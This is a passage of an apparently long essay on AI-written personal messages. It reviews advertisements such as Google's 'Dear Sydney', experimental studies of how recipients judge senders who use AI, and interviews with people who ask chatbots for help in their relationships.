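The anger online can't show what most viewers thought. People who find an ad mildly sweet rarely post about it, and journalists looking for reactions tend to quote the strongest ones. Many of the critics they quoted were writers, teachers or marketers, who have professional reasons to care about writing.

System1's *Google's Controversial AI Ad* (2024) gives better evidence about ordinary viewers. System1, a company that sells ad testing, showed "Dear Sydney" to a panel from the general public. The ad scored 4.4 on a scale from 1.0 to 5.9, a good result. However, viewers' happiness rose steadily while the father talked about his daughter and peaked just before Gemini appeared. Responses after that included some anger and sadness, though neither dominated. System1 concluded that people liked the ad despite the AI.

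The 4.4 is therefore a poor measure of whether viewers approved of the father using AI to write his daughter's letter. The panel responded to the whole story, half of which is about a girl who loves running, and System1 designed the score to predict whether an ad will help a brand grow. Google's own test before airing may have had the same weakness, but the company said only that the ad "tested well" and didn't give the questions or results.

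System1 thinks "Dear Sydney" went wrong by showing AI replacing human effort. It contrasts the ad with one from Adobe, in which a little girl uses Photoshop's AI tools to design a fantastical birthday invitation. The Adobe ad earned the top rating, five stars, and caused no controversy. System1's explanation is plausible, but the ads differ in many other ways. For example, a picture of an imaginary party is less personal than a letter about one's feelings, so viewers may have minded the subject more than how much the AI helped.

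### What other ads promise

Many other ads offer to spare people social effort. Their promises fall into four groups: better wording, no effort, no embarrassment, and company without other people.

Several 2024 ads for Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's phones and computers, promised to improve users' wording. D&AD's *Apple Intelligence/Mac* describes one called "Pudding". In it, an office worker named Dale finds that someone has stolen his chocolate pudding from the fridge and types a furious email demanding it back. Before sending it, he notices a reminder to "Find your kindness" and taps a button marked "Friendly". The software rewrites the demand as a polite request, and he gets his pudding back.

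Dale's email falls between assistance and delegation. He wrote the original and chose to be kind, but he skipped the hard part, which is finding kind words while angry. The button helps people who would otherwise have sent the furious version, and it helps their colleagues too, but anyone who would have calmed down and rewritten the email loses a little practice at doing so.

In another Apple ad, an office worker who wastes time and annoys his colleagues uses a "Professional" setting to make a casual email more formal. MacRumors' *Apple Shares New Ads Highlighting Apple Intelligence Features* (2024) describes his boss as impressed. TidBITS's *Misguided Apple Intelligence Ads* (2024) is less sure, and suggests that the boss simply can't believe this employee wrote it. If TidBITS is right, the ad accidentally shows a limit of AI-written messages, because people who know the sender well can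 compare the words with what else they know about him.

TidBITS complained that Apple was presenting its features as tools for people unwilling to make any effort. The clearest example is an ad in which a woman has forgotten her husband's birthday. Android Authority describes how their two children give him thoughtful presents while she has her iPhone turn some of his photos into a slideshow. He watches it with delight, and she smirks while a song plays with the words "I'm a genius". Android Authority objected that the ad treats a slideshow made in seconds as equal to gifts the children spent time, money and energy on. The wife gets credit for being thoughtful even though she forgot the birthday. If her husband found out, he would have the same reason to feel cheated as someone who receives an AI-written message.

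Apple used a forgetful spouse again in 2026. Charlton (2026), in *Apple Shares Videos for HomeView, Apple TV 4K, and HomePod Mini 2*, describes the launch film for HomeView, a small smart display for the home, which Apple released on October 13. During a family's busy morning, Siri, Apple's assistant, finds a French toast recipe in their messages, locates missing keys and checks the evening's plans. Cole (2026), in *We Are Living in a Golden Era of Stupid Tech Advertisements*, recounts that the father has forgotten he has a date with his wife that night, and says critics widely panned the film as out of touch with how real families interact.

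Other reviewers mostly found the advert exhausting. Creative Bloq's *Apple's HomeView advert is stressing people out* called it "stressful viewing" and asked who would want to be this family. Siegler (2026), in *Chaos isn't a Pit. Chaos is a Countertop*, called the three-minute film "pure chaos" and wrote that HomeView often seemed to make the mess worse. He wanted to yell at the family to focus instead of asking the device, and he doubted that any device could or should sort out their problems.

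These complaints are weaker evidence that viewers fear losing human contact than the reactions to "Dear Sydney". HomeView doesn't speak for anyone in the film, and the family uses it for a video call with the grandparents. Apple promises on its website that the device "keeps the whole home connected, entertained, and in the know." Couples have long kept shared calendars on the fridge to stay informed in the same way. Still, remembering a date can be a sign of care, and a husband who relies on Siri to remember it gives his wife less evidence that he was looking forward to the evening.

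Cole groups the HomeView father with a "clueless dad" in a 2025 ad for Meta AI and with the people in two office ads from autumn 2026. In OpenAI's November ad for its newest models, people use AI to finish reports they have put off, and nobody checks the results. In Microsoft's October ad for its Copilot assistant, a man jealous of a colleague's presentation whispers "make mine beautiful" and wins lavish praise for work he didn't do. The office ads are more about work than relationships, but they also offer other people's approval without the effort normally needed to earn it.

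Some ads promise to prevent embarrassment in person. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions a Gemini commercial from May 2024 that drew criticism on Reddit after "Dear Sydney" appeared. In one scene, a girl asks the chatbot what to say to her friends while they sit in front of her. This is a starker example of delegation than getting help with a fan letter to an Olympic champion, because the girl is handing over the kind of conversation in which children usually learn to talk to people.

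A 2024 Apple ad dealt with a more familiar embarrassment, forgetting someone's name. Gruber (2025) quotes a description in which the actor Bella Ramsey sees someone familiar approaching and asks Siri for the name of a person from a meeting at a restaurant the month before. Siri answers immediately. This is closer to assistance, because Siri supplies only the name and Ramsey still has to hold the conversation. Apple withdrew the ad in March 2025 because it had delayed the feature and customers couldn't use it, not because viewers objected.

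Cluely, a start-up with the slogan "cheat on everything", took the idea furthest. Its April 2025 launch video shows the co-founder Roy Lee on a date at a restaurant while a hidden AI assistant feeds him information and lines. He lies about his age and pretends to know about art. The date still goes badly, despite the AI's attempts to rescue it. Some viewers admired the video for getting attention, and others compared it to the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. Lee plainly made the video to provoke, so he may have intended the outrage.

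Google's 2025 Super Bowl ads were gentler, showing two men who get help from Gemini beforehand and then have to talk to people themselves. Google's *Watch Pixel’s new big game ads featuring Gemini Live* describes "Dream Job", in which a father talks through what he has learned as a parent and uses Gemini's questions and feedback to turn it into good interview answers. In "Party Blitz", a boyfriend uses Gemini to learn about football and still fumbles at times. If the coaching works as shown, both men get more practice than they would have had without it.

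The fourth promise, company without people, doesn't involve messaging anyone else. Friend is a pendant that listens to its wearer and replies by text. Ftrain's *Why So Bad, AI Ads?* describes how people mocked its 2024 launch video and quotes a question from the product's FAQ, "When will I receive my friend?" In autumn 2025 the company spent more than $1 million on posters across the New York subway, including one that read, "I'll never bail on our dinner plans."

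The slogan invites people to compare their friends with a chatbot, which makes one of the critics' fears a selling point. Many commuters wrote on the posters that AI was not a friend and that people should talk to real people. Friend's founder, Avi Schiffmann, said he had left white space so that people would comment. The graffiti therefore shows that some New Yorkers hated the idea, but not how many did. It also gave the campaign far more publicity than the posters alone would have.

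| Ad | Promise | What the AI does | Delegation or assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear Sydney" (Google, 2024) | Better words | Writes a child's fan letter | Delegation |
| "Pudding" (Apple, 2024) | Better words | Makes an angry email friendly | Some of each |
| Forgotten birthday (Apple, 2024) | No effort | Makes a present from photos | Delegation |
| HomeView (Apple, 2026) | No effort | Finds keys, a recipe and the evening's plans | Assistance |
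| Girl with her friends (Google, 2024) | No embarrassment | Tells her what to say | Delegation |
| Forgotten name (Apple, 2024) | No embarrassment | Supplies the name | Assistance |
| Restaurant date (Cluely, 2025) | No embarrassment | Feeds a man facts and lines | Delegation |
| "Party Blitz" (Google, 2025) | No embarrassment | Explains football beforehand | Assistance |
| Subway posters (Friend, 2025) | Company without people | Talks to the wearer | Neither; the worry is displacement |

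### Ads that put people first

Critics of "Dear Sydney" suggested several ways to fix it. The simplest, from Ftrain, was to make the girl's hero a hurdler from another country, so that the girl would write a short letter herself and Gemini would translate it. The case for using AI would then be access, since the two could not otherwise have understood each other. Digiday's *While AI isn’t bad, it does have a serious branding problem* proposed showing the girl brainstorming with her father and using AI only to refine their ideas. In the same article, Jamie MacEwan of the research firm Enders Analysis said companies keep running into trouble because the personal settings they choose to make AI relatable also make it easy to caricature AI as an intruder.

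Google's Gemini ad for the 2026 Super Bowl, "New Home", again shows a family but uses AI differently. A mother and her young son use Gemini to see what his empty new bedroom would look like with his own toys and bed in it. TechRadar's *Google redeems Gemini after awkward Olympics ad* praised the ad because the technology is "present, but never central". The mother reassures her son herself, and Gemini makes pictures for them to talk about.

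According to System1's *Did AI Kill the Super Bowl Star?* (2026), "New Home" scored 3.3, well above the averages of 2.1 for that year's AI-focused Super Bowl ads and 2.7 for all ads. System1 credits the human story. But "Dear Sydney", which Google withdrew, had scored 4.4 on System1's scale. This suggests that the scores reflect how moving an ad's story is, and are weak evidence of whether viewers accept the way its characters use AI. The gap doesn't show that viewers prefer AI to write children's letters, because the two ads ran at different events and told different stories.

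Anthropic released a comic ad around the same Super Bowl in which a man asks how to communicate better with his mother. The woman he asks talks like a chatbot playing therapist. She gives him sensible advice, such as listening and doing something together, then abruptly recommends a dating site for meeting older women. The ad mocks advertising inside chatbots, which OpenAI had announced for ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the campaign dishonest and said OpenAI would never run ads that way.

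In Anthropic's ad, asking AI about family is acceptable, and the only problem is a commercial interest corrupting the answer. The advice before the interruption would have the man talk to his mother himself, so it is coaching rather than delegation. The ad leaves open whether he would have been better off asking a sister or a friend.

A Meta film from July 2026 centres on people, with scenes of families, concerts and snowboarding. The narrator says of the company, "we're betting on people". Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’*, asked marketing scholars about the film. Mara Einstein, a professor of media studies at Queens College in New York, said it shows people having a great time without addressing how AI will affect them when they use Meta's platforms. Her criticism also applies to other companies' ads, because scenes of happy families don't show how a product affects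 family life.

### Whether such ads change behaviour

No published study appears to have tested whether ads like these make people more willing to delegate personal messages, or more accepting of others who do. The closest research is about sales. Marketing Brew cites a study in the *Journal of Hospitality Marketing & Management*, whose author Mesut Cicek said that mentioning AI tends to lower people's emotional trust in a product and so their intention to buy it. But people who distrust a product described as AI may still use ChatGPT to write a personal message, such as an apology.

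An ad could influence people even if they disliked it. A viewer who had never thought of having AI write a fan letter now knows it is possible, and may assume other parents already do it. The backlash could have the opposite effect, because anyone who read that "Dear Sydney" was a disgrace learned that many people look down on using AI this way, and might hide it or avoid it.

Usage figures can't show whether advertisements change how people use AI to write. Sending whole AI-written texts unedited became more common between YouGov's two polls, but chatbots also improved over those months, which could also explain the increase. A company could test the effect of an ad by showing it in some randomly chosen cities and not in others. Researchers would then ask people in both groups whether they had let AI write a personal message in the past month, and whether they would think less of a friend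 who did.

### Rules on marketing and design

Regulators have paid more attention to companion chatbots than to ads for AI-written messages. China's internet regulator came closest to the critics' concern in December 2025, when it published draft rules barring providers of human-like AI services from making the replacement of social interaction a design goal. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, so a tool that only writes birthday messages would probably fall outside it. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI where users might otherwise be misled, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. It does not forbid operators to sell a chatbot as a substitute for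 friends. The US advertising industry's self-regulatory body did challenge Apple's marketing of Apple Intelligence. According to BBB National Programs, which runs that body, it recommended that Apple change or drop claims about the availability of certain features because Apple had advertised them before customers could use them. The challenge did not concern the features' effect on human contact.

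## Experiments on how AI-written messages are received

Viewers of "Dear Sydney" were judging a stranger in an advertisement. In experiments, researchers typically ask people to imagine that a friend, colleague or stranger has sent them a message, which is closer to receiving one. They tell some participants, chosen at random, that AI wrote it. Everyone reads the same text, so a difference in ratings between the groups comes from what they believe about how the sender wrote it.

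### When recipients know about the AI

In one of the earlier tests, Liu, Kang and Wei (2024) asked 208 people to imagine that a close friend had sent them a message offering support, giving advice or marking their birthday. Depending on the scenario, the friend had written it alone, with AI or with another person's help. People whose friend had used AI thought the friend had made less effort, and they felt less satisfied with the friendship and less certain about it. Another person's help had a similar effect, so participants seem to have objected more to the friend getting help than to the use of AI in particular.

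Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, tested whether people's opinions of AI users depend on the task. In six preregistered studies, 3,935 British participants judged people who used tools such as ChatGPT for tasks ranging from writing computer code to writing wedding vows. Participants often thought worse of AI users, most of all when the task was personal. They saw someone who had AI write a love letter or an apology as lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy, and they also thought less of the letter itself. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, reports that participants were far less critical of people who had AI write a dinner recipe or organise a schedule.

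Participants judged people more harshly for using AI to write a love letter than a recipe, which a dislike of laziness alone would not explain. Claessens and colleagues think that when someone skips the effort on a personal task, people also conclude that the words are not really the sender's own and that the sender cares less. The results support both the effort-signal argument and the authorship argument but don't show which matters more, because participants who thought a letter was inauthentic also tended to think its sender was uncaring.

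*Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes a similar difference in research on organisations. People reacted badly when a boss used AI to express sympathy after a tragedy, but much less badly when a company used it to announce routine staff changes.

Recipients might think worse of a sender for using AI, or they might only learn less from the message. Pranav Khadpe and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to distinguish these two effects by including unpleasant messages as well as kind ones. In the larger of the two studies in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, 280 people imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a man called John, who then thanked them, apologised, bragged or blamed them. About half saw a note saying John had written parts of the message with AI.

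On a seven-point scale, the note lowered John's warmth rating from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised and from 5.59 to 4.76 when he thanked them. When he bragged or blamed them, his rating rose very slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. If people held AI use itself against John, his rating should have fallen for all four messages. This fits the earlier example of the 200 friends, in which AI made a kind letter weaker evidence of caring but not evidence of indifference.

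In a smaller study, Khadpe and colleagues measured this more directly by asking 119 people how likely a warm person, and then a cold person, would be to write as John did. They divided the first answer by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help tell warm people from cold ones. John's apology scored 0.75 without the AI note and 0.50 with it.

About half of the reasons that participants in the larger study gave for John using AI were that he needed help finding the right words, and only 9 of 145 were that he didn't care about the other person. They still thought he was less competent. The finding about brags and blame is less certain than the one about apologies, because each group had only about 35 people and the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

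### Light help, heavy help and honesty

The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, a summary of the British studies, reports that the penalty for using AI on personal messages persisted when users admitted to it, gave good reasons for it or finished the task themselves. Honesty and partial use may still have reduced the penalty. Participants also knew about the AI whether or not the user admitted to it. A real sender who says nothing will probably get away with it, which makes the choice to admit it harder.

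Other experiments suggest that people's reactions depend heavily on the kind of help AI gives. Glikson and Asscher (2023) found that people considered an apology less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had used AI. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* reports that this effect was smaller when the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar, which fits the distinction between assistance and delegation.

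Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), compared light and heavy use of AI. They showed 547 people a short text in favour of remote work by someone called JT, either as a work email or as a social media post. They told one group that JT wrote it alone, another that he wrote part of it and used AI to refine and present his thoughts, and a third that AI wrote all of it without his oversight.

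For the email, average trust in JT on a seven-point scale was 5.53 when he wrote alone, 5.38 when AI helped lightly and 4.11 when AI did everything. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. On social media, light help lowered trust from 5.59 to 4.80, and trust was 4.15 when AI did everything. One participant wrote that social media posts should be "from the heart", which may be why the same help seemed worse there.

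People do not always judge a text less harshly when AI only helped to write it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice that they believed came from a human, from AI, or from both together. They rated the advice they attributed to a human as the most empathic, and the joint advice as no better than the AI's. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that readers who learned a person had used AI as a tool judged a short story as harshly as if AI had written it alone.

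The table puts these penalties on a common scale. The effect sizes for Khadpe and Sahebi were calculated from their published averages and standard deviations.

| Message | AI use that readers knew about | What they rated | Effect size of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of email (*Blissful (A)Ignorance*) | Wrote everything | Overall impression of the sender | 1.7 |
| Apology (Khadpe and colleagues) | Wrote parts | Sender's warmth | 1.3 |
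| Thanks (Khadpe and colleagues) | Wrote parts | Sender's warmth | 0.9 |
| Work email (Sahebi and colleagues) | Wrote everything | Trust in the sender | 1.1 |
| Work email (Sahebi and colleagues) | Refined the sender's thoughts | Trust in the sender | 0.2, could be chance |
| Social media post (Sahebi and colleagues) | Refined the sender's thoughts | Trust in the sender | 0.7 |
| Medical advice (*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*) | Worked with a human | Empathy of the advice | 0.3 |

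The studies measured different things, so small gaps between rows mean little. Still, people marked down an apology partly written by AI far more than a work email that AI had refined. One likely reason is that an apology is supposed to show feeling, while an email about remote work mainly gives an opinion. The wording of the disclosure may also matter. Saying that AI helped "refine and present" JT's thoughts implies that he had thoughts of his own, whereas saying that AI wrote "parts" of an apology leaves the recipient unsure whether it wrote the expression of regret. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to keep the message the same and change only the description of the help.

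Sahebi's participants also answered general questions about disclosure. They rated the importance of disclosing AI help at 5.40 out of 7 on average. They also said a disclosure would barely change their view of a text, with an average answer of 4.17 where 4 meant no change. Yet people who learned that AI had written everything trusted JT much less. They may have misjudged how they would react, or the general question may have made them think of light help. Sahebi and colleagues point out that this creates an awkward incentive, because people want to know about AI use but trust writers less for disclosing it.

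### When nobody mentions AI

Most recipients never learn whether AI wrote a message. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar tested what people assume when nobody tells them. In November 2024 they showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex. The email was either a thank-you from a close friend, a nanny's application, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had written every version.

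The groups differed only in what they knew. Zhu and Molnar combined ratings of ten traits, such as friendliness and sincerity, into a score with an average of about zero.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email without AI | 0.39 |
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or AI could have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

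People who were told nothing about how the email was written rated Alex as favorably as people who believed he had written every word. Ratings fell by 1.33 points (from 0.39 to −0.94) when people knew for certain that AI had written it, but by only 0.26 points when they were directly reminded that it might have. If people weigh the two possibilities by how likely they think each is, those who were reminded put the chance that AI wrote the email at about 19% (0.26 ÷ 1.33).

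Zhu and Molnar call this striking because 46% of the same participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the past two weeks. But someone who used AI for one message in that time may have sent a hundred others without it, so 19% could be a reasonable guess, or even too high, for a message written entirely by AI. The group that knew nothing provides stronger evidence of trust, because it behaved as if the chance were zero.

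The result held up when the two researchers repeated the experiment seven months later. In *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, Dolan (2026) reports that 654 more Americans read new messages, including a dating profile and a text apologising for a cancelled dinner. This time participants also rated how much mental effort the sender had made and how well the message reflected the sender's real feelings. Lower ratings on these two measures statistically accounted for the whole penalty. This fits the effort-signal argument, but participants who already disliked the sender may have given low ratings on every question.

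Molnar reports in the University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* that participants who used AI at least every other day were as trusting of others as those who never used it. When they knew a message involved AI, the frequent users penalised it slightly less than the non-users did.

Dating app users may be warier of AI-written messages. A Blockchain Research Lab article, *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026), mentions that six in ten believe they have read one. This is consistent with Zhu and Molnar, since a person can believe that a past match used ChatGPT and still take a new message at face value.

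Readers who suspect that AI wrote a message would have trouble telling whether they are right. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read descriptions that people or AI had written for work, dating and home-rental profiles. Participants identified the AI-written ones little better than chance. They relied on misleading clues, such as family stories and contractions, which they took as signs of a human writer. The experiments used AI from before ChatGPT, and text from newer models is unlikely to be easier to spot.

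Poor detection matters because suspicion alone can do harm. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2019 that people who expected a mix of human-written and AI-written Airbnb profiles put less trust in the hosts they suspected of using AI, as Sahebi and colleagues also note. If people can't tell who used AI, some of that distrust must fall on hosts who wrote their own profiles. Robbins and Blundell predicted that people who avoid AI would be harmed in this way. This harm hardly appeared in Zhu and Molnar's experiments, because recipients had to think of AI before they could suspect anyone of using it.

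In the best-known experiment with live conversation, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of strangers discuss an issue by text, and gave some of them one-tap AI suggestions known as "smart replies". *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* (Dolan, 2023) reports that people with the tool used more positive language and saw each other more positively. They also exchanged messages about 10% faster. But the more someone suspected a partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative and friendly the partner seemed.

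Researchers randomly chose who got the smart replies, so the faster and warmer talk is an effect of the tool. Suspicion was not randomly assigned, however, and participants may have found a partner cold first and then blamed smart replies. In the later experiments, researchers fixed this weakness by telling randomly chosen people that AI wrote the message, and they still found a penalty. But these experiments used one-way messages, and Molnar's team has not tested what happens when people can reply.

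People can also put some of the blame on AI when a conversation goes wrong. An earlier experiment by Hohenstein and Jung (2020), which Khadpe and colleagues discuss, found that people held their partner less responsible for a bad outcome when they knew AI had helped with the messages. Hohenstein and Jung compared this to the crumple zone of a car. The finding suggests that telling the other person about the AI could sometimes help the sender, for example when a complaint comes out harsher than intended.

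The main findings therefore still hold for chatbots that write whole letters, not just for canned replies. Khadpe's messages came from GPT-4 and Zhu and Molnar's first set came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. Better writing is unlikely to remove the penalty for known AI use, because participants penalised the same text they praised when they thought a person had written it. But it could make secret use more rewarding, since the sender would get credit for a better letter.

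### Why AI empathy can score both higher and lower

In some experiments on empathy, people find AI's replies more understanding than a person's. In others, they find the same reply less understanding if they think AI wrote it. Both can be true, because people respond both to what a reply says and to who they think wrote it.

In a study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and got a reply from either a person or AI, labelled, sometimes falsely, as coming from one or the other. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, AI's replies generally came across as more supportive, but people felt less heard when they believed the reply came from AI. When the labels were accurate, the two kinds of reply did equally well.

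As an invented example, suppose people rate how heard they feel out of 7, AI's wording adds half a point, and labeling the message as AI-written takes half a point away.

| | Label names a person | Label names AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the reply | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| AI wrote the reply | 5.5 | 5.0 |

AI-written messages score half a point higher than human-written ones under either label, and messages labeled as human score half a point higher than those labeled as AI, whoever wrote them. When the labels are accurate (top left and bottom right), the two effects cancel out and both kinds of message score 5.0. A study that tested only one row or one column would find a clear difference and could easily mislead its readers about AI empathy as a whole.

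People value the same empathic message less when they believe AI wrote it, and this label effect is well established. Rubin and colleagues (2025) found it in a series of nine studies with more than 6,000 people, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI wrote every reply but some were labelled as human. The more participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit the reply, the less empathic they found it. This is closer to everyday delegation, where a friend signs the message and the recipient wonders whether ChatGPT helped write it.

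Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found the same pattern when people were getting to know someone. Participants felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one, but only if they thought the AI was human. Dorigoni and Giardino, in *The illusion of empathy*, compared messages for emotional occasions attributed to different sources, including a close friend, a florist, Google and ChatGPT. Naming ChatGPT as the source most reduced how authentic and respectful people found the message. A florist's message isn't personal either, so the drop doesn't come only from losing a friend's words.

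One explanation is that people want more from comfort than the right words. A friend who replies has chosen to spend time on them, while AI gives up nothing by replying. This would also explain why participants in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* tended to pick a human when they had the choice. But most of these experiments compare comfort from a human with comfort from AI. A friend who sends AI's words has at least decided to get in touch, so the penalty may differ in size. None of these experiments tested replies that a friend wrote personally with comments from AI.

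### Senders' guilt

*Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* (Hass, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, reports five experiments on how senders feel about using AI for heartfelt messages. Participants imagined writing messages such as a birthday card, a love letter or an email of appreciation to someone they loved. In every scenario, those who imagined using AI felt guiltier than those who imagined writing the message themselves.

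Hass and her colleagues traced the guilt to dishonesty by varying the situation and seeing when the guilt faded. Participants felt no guilt about a greeting card with a printed verse, because everybody knows the sender didn't write it. Having a friend secretly write the message felt just as bad as using AI. The guilt was weaker if the recipient was an acquaintance or never got the message. Givi and colleagues call the underlying problem a "source-credit discrepancy", a gap between who wrote the words and who appears to have written them.

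If people objected to AI itself, they should have felt less guilty when a friend wrote the message. The undelivered message is also a useful comparison, because the sender skipped the same effort but misled nobody. However, participants only predicted how they would feel. Someone who actually sends an AI-written birthday message may feel briefly guilty, then forget about it when the recipient writes back delighted.

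Hass expects that telling the recipient about the AI would reduce the sender's guilt, because it leaves no false impression. But she says in TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living* that it could also hurt the recipient, which would give the sender a different reason to feel guilty. Claessens's studies suggest this is a real risk. Senders feel bad mainly about hiding the AI, while recipients mind mainly what using it implies about effort and care, so disclosure may help the sender more than the recipient.

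She advises writing an honest first draft before asking AI to sharpen it. This keeps the words mostly the sender's own and preserves some of the practice that critics fear people will lose.

### From imagined friends to real ones

Most of these experiments use an invented sender and a single message. Participants have no history with John, JT or Alex, so they judge him almost entirely by the message. After thirty years of marriage, one AI-written card may hardly change a wife's opinion of her husband, or it may hurt her more than a stranger's card could. Collins mentions a newlywed who wrote on Reddit that she was deeply hurt to discover her partner had used ChatGPT for his vows. An experiment with a fictional sender can't show which reaction is more common.

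People can also see AI use as a sign of effort when they know the person. Most participants interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) saw it that way. One participant, Kelly, nearly cried when she learned that her mother had been asking AI how to talk to her. Her mother was looking for help with the relationship, which is different from generating an apology to get it over with. The experiments tell participants that a sender used AI, but seldom give them such a good reason for its use.

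Describing the AI use so plainly may exaggerate the penalty, because people are almost never told in real life that AI wrote a whole message and the sender changed nothing. They are more likely to notice an odd phrase, wonder about it and perhaps ask. The sender can then explain, laugh it off or lie, and how that conversation goes may matter more to the relationship than the original message. None of the experiments follows friends through such a conversation.

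Attitudes may also change as AI becomes more ordinary. Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB told ABC News that people will probably settle on norms about when using it is appropriate. Frequent users in Zhu and Molnar's experiments were already a little more forgiving, although they may have been more relaxed about AI before they started using it. There is still no evidence of a general change. The penalty in Zhu and Molnar's second experiment was as clear as in the first, and the penalty for creative writing held throughout the period studied. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, wonders whether that will last once people have grown up with AI.

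People generally don't feel deceived by the printed verse in a greeting card, but they don't take it as proof of much thought either. If AI-written birthday messages came to be accepted in the same way, senders might feel less guilty and recipients might judge them less harshly. Recipients would then look for care in something else, such as a handwritten line below the message.

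## Interviews with people who use AI for personal messages

Other researchers have asked real users why they turn to AI and what they learn from it. Some users say they learned ways of talking from AI that they now use without it. Other accounts describe people who can no longer answer a message without consulting a chatbot.

### Strategy before wording

*From Content to Strategy*, the study in which Kelly described her mother's efforts, draws on interviews with 26 people aged 19 to 30, 21 of them Chinese. The researchers posted on Rednote, Reddit and Facebook to find people who had asked AI for advice on communicating with others, and found more through the people they reached, so everyone in the study had already chosen to use AI this way.

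Participants were glad to have AI write or polish their work messages because they wanted to sound polite and avoid mistakes. With partners, friends and family, they mainly wanted advice on what to do. They usually described the situation and asked what the other person might be thinking, then asked how to respond or rehearsed the conversation. Carol, who works in sales, said she takes the general direction from AI but changes the wording, which she often finds imprecise.

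Taking AI's advice on whether to apologise, and for what, can be delegation even if the person writes the apology. It is delegation if they follow the advice without weighing it, and participants said they weighed it.

Coco lost all her money to a scammer while living away from home, and felt blamed by her parents' reaction. AI suggested that they were worried. When she later explained her feelings to them, they were understanding, and she says she has shared more with them since. Richard, who is blind, was heartbroken when his parents wouldn't let him go to his grandfather's funeral. He thought they saw him as a burden. AI suggested that they feared for his safety in the crowd and thought the grief might overwhelm him. In both cases the chatbot had only one side of the story, so its explanation was a guess, which Coco was able to check by talking to her parents.

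Several participants preferred to ask AI rather than friends, who they said would take their side whatever had happened. Jimmy added that asking a person for help feels like owing them a favour. Some of these conversations might otherwise have been with a friend, which is the worry about displacement. But Lisa turned to AI only when she had no ideas of her own, and Phoebe only after other people's answers had disappointed her.

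Interviewees' faith in AI as a neutral judge looks optimistic, because a chatbot that is given only one side of a quarrel and tends to agree with it can make the quarrel worse as well as help to settle it. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) interviewed 17 young adults in the United States, recruited through a university mailing list and Reddit and selected for mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. One man said he apologised after a chatbot told him he was in the wrong in an argument. But when ChatGPT agreed with him, he felt surer of himself and suggested that the other person ask it too. Another participant wanted AI to stop making the absent person seem like a villain.

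### A third party only one partner knows about

Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, studied how people talk publicly about using AI in romantic relationships. They collected 131 Reddit posts, videos, articles and essays from 2023 to 2026, and did no interviews. In 62 of these sources, people described their own use of AI, and in 26, someone described a partner's use.

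They use the term *articulation labor* for the work of turning a feeling into words that a partner can take in. They distinguish it from having the feeling, which nobody can do for someone else. One Reddit user was sorry but couldn't find a way to say so without sounding defensive. People in this position feel the remorse themselves but use AI to word the apology.

Feeling and wording aren't always separate. Another user couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until ChatGPT asked them a question. If a chatbot suggests "hurt" and the user agrees, the chatbot has helped shape the feeling as well as the sentence. Wang and Luppi accept that if this happens often, feeling and wording are better seen as ends of a spectrum.

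A *covert triad* is a relationship that looks like two people talking but includes a third party that only one of them knows about. The idea comes from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued that adding a third person to a pair changes the relationship because the newcomer can mediate, take sides or share secrets with one of the others. AI becomes a third party when it interprets the other person and proposes what to say, but not when it only corrects spelling. For example, a woman may think she is arguing with her husband when a chatbot has read her messages without her consent and worked out his answers.

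Finding out that a partner used AI can change how someone sees months of messages. One woman posted about learning that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for several months of apologies. The top comment objected mainly to the lying. Another woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but his use of it led to some difficult conversations, and she decided it showed that he cared. One couple used ChatGPT together. They kept having the same argument about chores, so they turned on its voice mode and asked it to explain each side to the other.

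Negative reactions to disclosure far outnumber positive ones in Wang and Luppi's collection, whereas most interviewees in *From Content to Strategy* saw other people's use of AI as a sign of effort. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers found their material. Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which tend to find people with a grievance. The interviewees all used AI themselves and were probably picturing someone who asks it for advice. Even so, a few disliked the idea of others using it. Phoebe said it would feel like the other person was taking a shortcut in building a relationship with her.

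### Two ways to write to a professor

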